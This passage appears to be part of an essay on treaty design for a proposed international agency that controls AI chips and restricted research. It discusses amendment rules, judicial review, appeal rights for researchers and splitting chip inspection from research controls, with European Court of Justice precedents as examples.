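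The first draft already requires consent to change an article's purpose, but not to change the definition of restricted research, which determines who comes under the agency's authority. A better rule would let a majority adjust numbers, such as the 16-chip limit, within a range fixed by the treaty. Adding a new field of research, or setting a limit low enough to cover home computers, would need every member's consent. Getting that consent would be slow if a dangerous method appeared in an unexpected field, so a temporary ban of a few days might be needed in the meantime.

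Judicial review can limit an international body's powers or expand them. In 2000 the European Court of Justice struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because the European Community had exceeded its powers. But in 1963 and 1964 the same court had ruled that Community law applied directly to individuals and overrode national law, although neither principle was in the founding treaty. Those rulings enlarged the Community's power more than most of its officials could have. A court inside the chip agency might likewise side with the agency too often.

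National courts may be a safer check. The UN Security Council used to freeze people's assets with no independent review. In 2008 the European Court of Justice, which is outside the UN, annulled the European measures freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because he had no chance to defend himself. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to hear such complaints. Neither of MIRI's drafts gives researchers a right of appeal. Letting them challenge a ban in their own country's courts would slow enforcement, and Chinese courts would offer little protection.

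The most useful safeguard is probably to separate the agencies. In the first draft, chip tracking, research controls and intelligence all come under one Director-General, who can also create and disband divisions. A chip inspectorate under its own treaty would have no power over research, and it could keep tracking chips even if governments rejected or abandoned the research treaty. The two agencies would need to share some information, because inspectors who check permitted training runs have to know which methods are banned, but a published list could provide that.
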